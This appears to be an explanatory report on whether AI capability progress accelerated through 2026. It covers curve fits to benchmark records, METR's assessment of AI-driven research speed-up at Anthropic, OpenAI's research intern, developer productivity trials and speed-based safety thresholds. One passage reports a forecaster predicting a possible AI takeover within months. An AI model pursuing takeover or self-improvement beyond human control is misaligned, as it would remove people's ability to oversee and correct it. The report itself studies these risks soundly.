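Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the alternatives more thoroughly than the earlier analysis. It fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the Epoch index, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on a coding test called WeirdML. It fitted each curve to the early part of a record, compared the curve's predictions with later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits the past well but predicts badly.

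The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for models with and without reasoning gave the best predictions. The lines did not have to meet, so they could show a step, a change of slope or both. They showed both, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine the exact pattern of growth.

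A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. This benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. AI companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions, which may be why progress there did not speed up. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models, which is too little to tell reliably whether progress sped up. AI may still have accelerated mostly on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

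Later results count against a simple one-time gain. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 on the Epoch index in December 2024. If growth had then returned to 8.3 points a year, the record would have reached 155 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, so the record had risen by about 13 points a year since o1.

METR's original data show hardly any jump when reasoning models arrived. The time horizon of o1-preview was 22 minutes, compared with 19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months earlier. In October 2024 an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes. Most of the acceleration came later. Between o1 in December 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the record rose from 39 to 289 minutes, doubling about every four months. If the comparison ends instead with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days before Opus 4.5, the doubling time is nearly five and a half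 months.

A one-time boost can also take several years to arrive. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. This training used little computing power at first, so developers could expand it much faster than their total budgets. Suppose the training began at 1% of the budget and grew tenfold a year while the budget grew threefold. It would take up the whole budget in just under four years, and could then grow no faster than the budget.

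The computing power that models use while answering has a similar limit. Ord argues that much recent progress has come from spending more on each task, and that these costs are rising exponentially. Some models already cost nearly as much per hour to run as a person costs to employ. If Ord is right, developers can't sustain the same rate of progress by spending more, and growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

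By the summer of 2026, the Epoch index showed no sign of a return to the slower rate. Epoch AI describes the record for reasoning models as rising in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This rules out a boost that had already ended, but not one that will end in 2027. Even if the slope had returned to its old value in November 2026, the faster period would have added about 18 points, or a little over two years of progress at the old rate.

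The record can also speed up without any type of model speeding up. It follows whichever type is ahead, and in late 2024 a faster-improving type overtook a slower one. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes the same effect in AI companies' revenue. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Whether such an acceleration lasts depends on how long the faster-growing part keeps its pace.

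These records also can't isolate the cause of the 2024 acceleration. The first reasoning models appeared around the time developers increased reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power while answering. Epoch AI notes that these changes overlapped but were not identical. All of them could have happened without AI speeding up its own development, so the acceleration is weak evidence for a research feedback loop.

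### S-curves fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off. Their best fit put the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, at 6 June 2025.

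This type of S-curve has its inflection at half the ceiling. METR estimated the best model's time horizon at 91 minutes in April 2025 and 137 minutes in August, so the ceiling would be between about 3 and 4.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data, had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours. The wide interval around that estimate made the result inconclusive, but by April 2026 the longest estimated horizon was about 17 hours. METR's warning about long horizons applies to this figure, but it would have to be almost four times too high to fit the simple S-curve, even with the higher ceiling.

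The S-curve also matched the growth rate poorly. On an S-curve, the proportional growth rate falls from the beginning and has halved by the inflection point, but METR's doubling times had shortened, meaning that growth had sped up. The S-curve still fitted the 15 models closely because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, so the few longest horizons had the most influence on the fit. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, which weights every doubling equally.

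Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning. The basic curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was expected to reach its own in June 2026. Until about July 2026, this model predicts much the same horizons as METR's exponential trend, so earlier data can't distinguish them. Later horizons could, but METR needs longer tasks to measure them reliably. The Epoch index kept rising after July, which is some evidence against a plateau, although the index measures something different.

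METR says it has seen no evidence of slowing, and that the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any precise inflection date. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile existing forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

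Several S-curves multiplied together can look roughly exponential for as long as new ones keep starting. Anton Howes similarly sees economic growth as a series of one-time gains. If AI progress works this way, the recent rate will last only as long as developers keep finding improvements as large as the one from reasoning.

### A possible second change since late 2025

The newest evidence comes from a single company. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Globaia reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since then. The new rate is 1.9 times the old, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

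This estimate depends on choices that a short record can't settle. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic had met the same difficulty in April 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the company's earlier models. Its fit showed the slope rising 1.9-fold with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3-fold with a break at Claude Opus 4.6, less than three months later. The second fit had only two months of data after the break, so a jump to one very good model looked like a large change in slope.

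Unreleased models help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting rise in growth rate. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but the newer internal models lie on a steeper line. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

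Part of Anthropic's acceleration may have been catching up. In Epoch AI's public data, Anthropic's best model at the start of October 2025 was 3.4 points behind the record that GPT-5 Pro set that month. By June 2026 Anthropic held the record. Its best score had risen by 15.6 points and the overall record by 12.2, so more than a fifth of Anthropic's gain came from closing the gap. Over those eight months the record rose at a rate of 18 points a year, faster than the average of 14 since September 2024, but the uncertainty in the first and last scores is large enough to explain the difference.

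METR also considers this explanation. If Anthropic trailed other companies in 2025, the lower figure of 1.4 may be more accurate. But if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests, 1.4 would be too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's concern that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

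The jump in the public record to 174 in November 2026 fits a steeper slope, but it comes from one model, and Globaia leaves open whether it was a one-off. Even if the new slope is real, it may have risen once and stayed there, or it may still be rising. Globaia cites forecasts that 2027 would bring about two years of progress at the old rate if the pace doubled and then held constant, or four to five years if a feedback loop kept raising it.

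## What AI companies measure about their own research speed

Anthropic's scores may have risen faster since October 2025 because AI is speeding up the company's research, or for some other reason. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own figures, which describe three different quantities. One is the share of research work that AI does, which can rise without research going much faster. Another is the speed-up, meaning how much faster research goes than it would without AI. If AI doubles the overall pace of progress and the speed-up stays the same after that, the growth rate rises once. A research feedback loop keeps accelerating progress only if the speed-up keeps growing.

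### How a large share can bring a small speed-up

The share of a company's new code that AI writes doesn't show how much more code the company produces. If AI writes 80% of the code and the engineers still write as much as they used to, the company produces five times as much as before. With the same 80% share, it produces no more than before if the engineers write a fifth as much and spend the rest of their time checking the AI's work. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes a similar objection, that nobody knows how to convert the share of AI-written code into a speed-up for engineers.

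Faster coding also speeds up research only to the extent that coding was slowing it down. If a ten-month project includes three months of coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast, the project still takes 7.4 months. The next table gives the overall speed-up for other cases, assuming that project steps happen one after another.

| Share of project time that AI speeds up | AI does this part 4 times as fast | 8 times as fast | Instantly |
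|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 2.5 times | 3.3 times | 5 times |

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Anthropic has already run into this limit because its staff now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck.

A given increase in the share of a project that AI automates speeds up research much more when that share is already high. If AI does its part instantly, automating tasks that took 50% of the project's time doubles the pace, and so does going from 90% to 95%. A steadily rising share could therefore have little effect on research speed for years and then a very large one.

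### Anthropic's figures

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code ignores their quality.

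Some of the extra work would never have been worth a person's time. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, though, so the fixes didn't save it four years of work.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses the company's own models to classify its AI research by how much of it AI does. InfoCom reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of this work with people giving only general direction, up from 1% in March. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam says that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the research tasks but completed none with full autonomy. One could therefore describe the automated share as more than 90%, 26% or zero, depending on how much human involvement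 "automated" allows.

Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code is and shouldn't be read as real-world training speed-ups. The results are good evidence that Claude improved at this task, but most research lacks the task's fixed goal and automatic score.

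### Agents attempting research

In a more open-ended test, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find out whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power.

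The agents designed every experiment themselves, which is a much broader achievement than speeding up existing code. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents also had more time. Two people working normal hours for a week would put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total.

Anthropic has tested research judgement separately. It took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful approach, showed Claude models only the work before that point, and asked the models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had turned out, judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

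These moments favoured the AI because Anthropic had picked ones where the researcher chose badly. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better than the researcher only about 20% of the time. On an even mix of the two, the best model would do better roughly 40% of the time. The improvement over five months is still notable, since choosing what to try next is one of the main tasks people still do themselves.

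### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) uses the term for AI that, under human direction, completes clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much people may help. People intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months.

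OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time than the staff had worked. An agent that runs for eight hours adds a workday to the total even if it spends them on a useless idea. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

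Some of OpenAI's other figures come closer to measuring research speed. Researchers who run experiments ran more of them in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. The number of posts has fallen in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for such help saw attendance decline, and one stopped holding them. But OpenAI's supply of computing power also grew, which could explain some of the extra experiments. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures suggest.

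### Trials of developer speed

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers still believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

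The slowdown applies to the tools of that time, but people misjudging their own speed is still a problem for company surveys. The developers believed they were working 1.25 times as fast when they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by about half. In March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff reported producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. If that estimate was too high by the same proportion, the true figure was about 2.7 times. There is no strong reason to assume the same proportion, and Anthropic says only that it expects the real figure to be somewhat lower than four.

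METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up trial that began in August 2025. Developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited ones took an estimated 4% less. Neither estimate clearly ruled out the possibility that AI had no effect. METR considered the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back tasks that they did not want to do unaided. AI probably helped a great deal with these tasks, so the trial likely understated the speed-up.

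Current AI tools are hard to test because a fair trial needs people who will work without AI, and fewer will agree to that as AI becomes more useful. Surveys avoid this difficulty but depend on people's estimates of how productive they would have been without AI. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

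### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also calculated that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, though their main estimate is closer to the threshold than Naam's.

Naam's main evidence comes from OpenAI, whose models succeeded without human help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. The figure for July was similar to the average for January to July. From benchmark scores, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours, though he warns that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

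OpenAI's researchers handed far more work to agents during 2026, but the agents' ability to finish research tasks alone did not clearly improve. The level of AI's contribution rose, but this measure gave no sign that it would keep rising. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argued that further acceleration would need exponentially more money and computing power, and that AI progress had shown no sign of speeding up.

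The 15-minute figure is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but these rates can include tasks where people helped. Researchers were also giving agents higher-level work. If this made the tasks in each time category harder for AI, success rates could stay flat while the agents improved.

AI can also speed up research while still needing human help. A researcher who corrects an agent twice may still finish a day's work by lunchtime. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

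The AI critic Gary Marcus raises a related objection to Anthropic's figures in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*. He argues that the company has shown only faster coding under human control, and that human-level AI will require new ideas. Anthropic replies that major ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making systems larger, finding what breaks and fixing it. If Anthropic is right, AI could raise the growth rate for years without producing a major idea, but progress might stall when the current approach reaches its limits.

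Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that AI progress has sped up, but argue that each gain takes more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Noahpinion contrasts their view with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's. He expects progress in AI research to follow the same path as in mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a major open problem in 2026. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, because it offers quick, definite checks that research often lacks.

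### Anthropic's overall pace

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

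In its own assessment, published in November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held around fifteen interviews. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

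METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people rather than by contributing fully autonomously.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster algorithms must improve to double the overall rate of AI progress. Capability depends on better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.

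Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress requires nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that labour must have become four to nine times as productive, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI. She raises this estimate to perhaps ten times because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner.

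The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated a roughly twelvefold gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. This is close to Cotra's estimate but doesn't strongly confirm it, because the figure comes from interviews and informal polls, the type of evidence that misled METR's developers. Her result also depends on how much labour matters. If labour's share were a third instead of a half, a two- to threefold gain in algorithms would require 8 to 27 times as much labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

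Because the easier ideas run out, as she notes, Anthropic can hold its new pace only if AI's contribution keeps rising or computing power grows faster. A doubling that lasted for years would therefore be evidence that AI's help was growing, even if the pace did not increase further.

thezvi reports that METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. METR was not confident in this, since its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

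Anthropic said it had redacted so much of METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

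METR took no payment from Anthropic. Its estimate was higher than some informed observers had expected. In spring 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly speed up progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that after METR's report, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts and Christiano predicted very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. These changes show how seriously forecasters took the report, but they are not independent evidence of a speed-up.

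### Safety thresholds based on speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's paraphrase of the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

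Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agrees they posed a low risk of catastrophe. McCandlish said in early November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy.

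The disagreement is partly about how much of the speedup must come from AI. A figure of 1.8 is too low if AI must account for the full doubling by itself, but Anthropic has crossed the threshold if overall progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the main cause. The baseline also matters, because METR compared recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI's contribution became large.

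OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a higher bar for its most serious level of AI self-improvement. One way to reach it was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

Most other safety thresholds concern how capable a model is, not how quickly it got there. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI put tighter restrictions on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. A speed threshold addresses the danger that new abilities will arrive faster than people can prepare for them. Requiring the speed to be sustained prevents one unusually good model from counting as a lasting acceleration.

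The drawback is delay. If scores on Anthropic's index are uncertain by three points in either direction, as on the Epoch index, the old and new paths take about five months to become clearly distinct. By then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in ten months at the old pace. Anthropic's policy reduces the delay by also counting acceleration the company expects, but this leaves much to the company's own judgement.

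Restricting one model after a warning may also not be enough to slow research. In the week after OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra, the computing power it allocated to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59%. Experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed.
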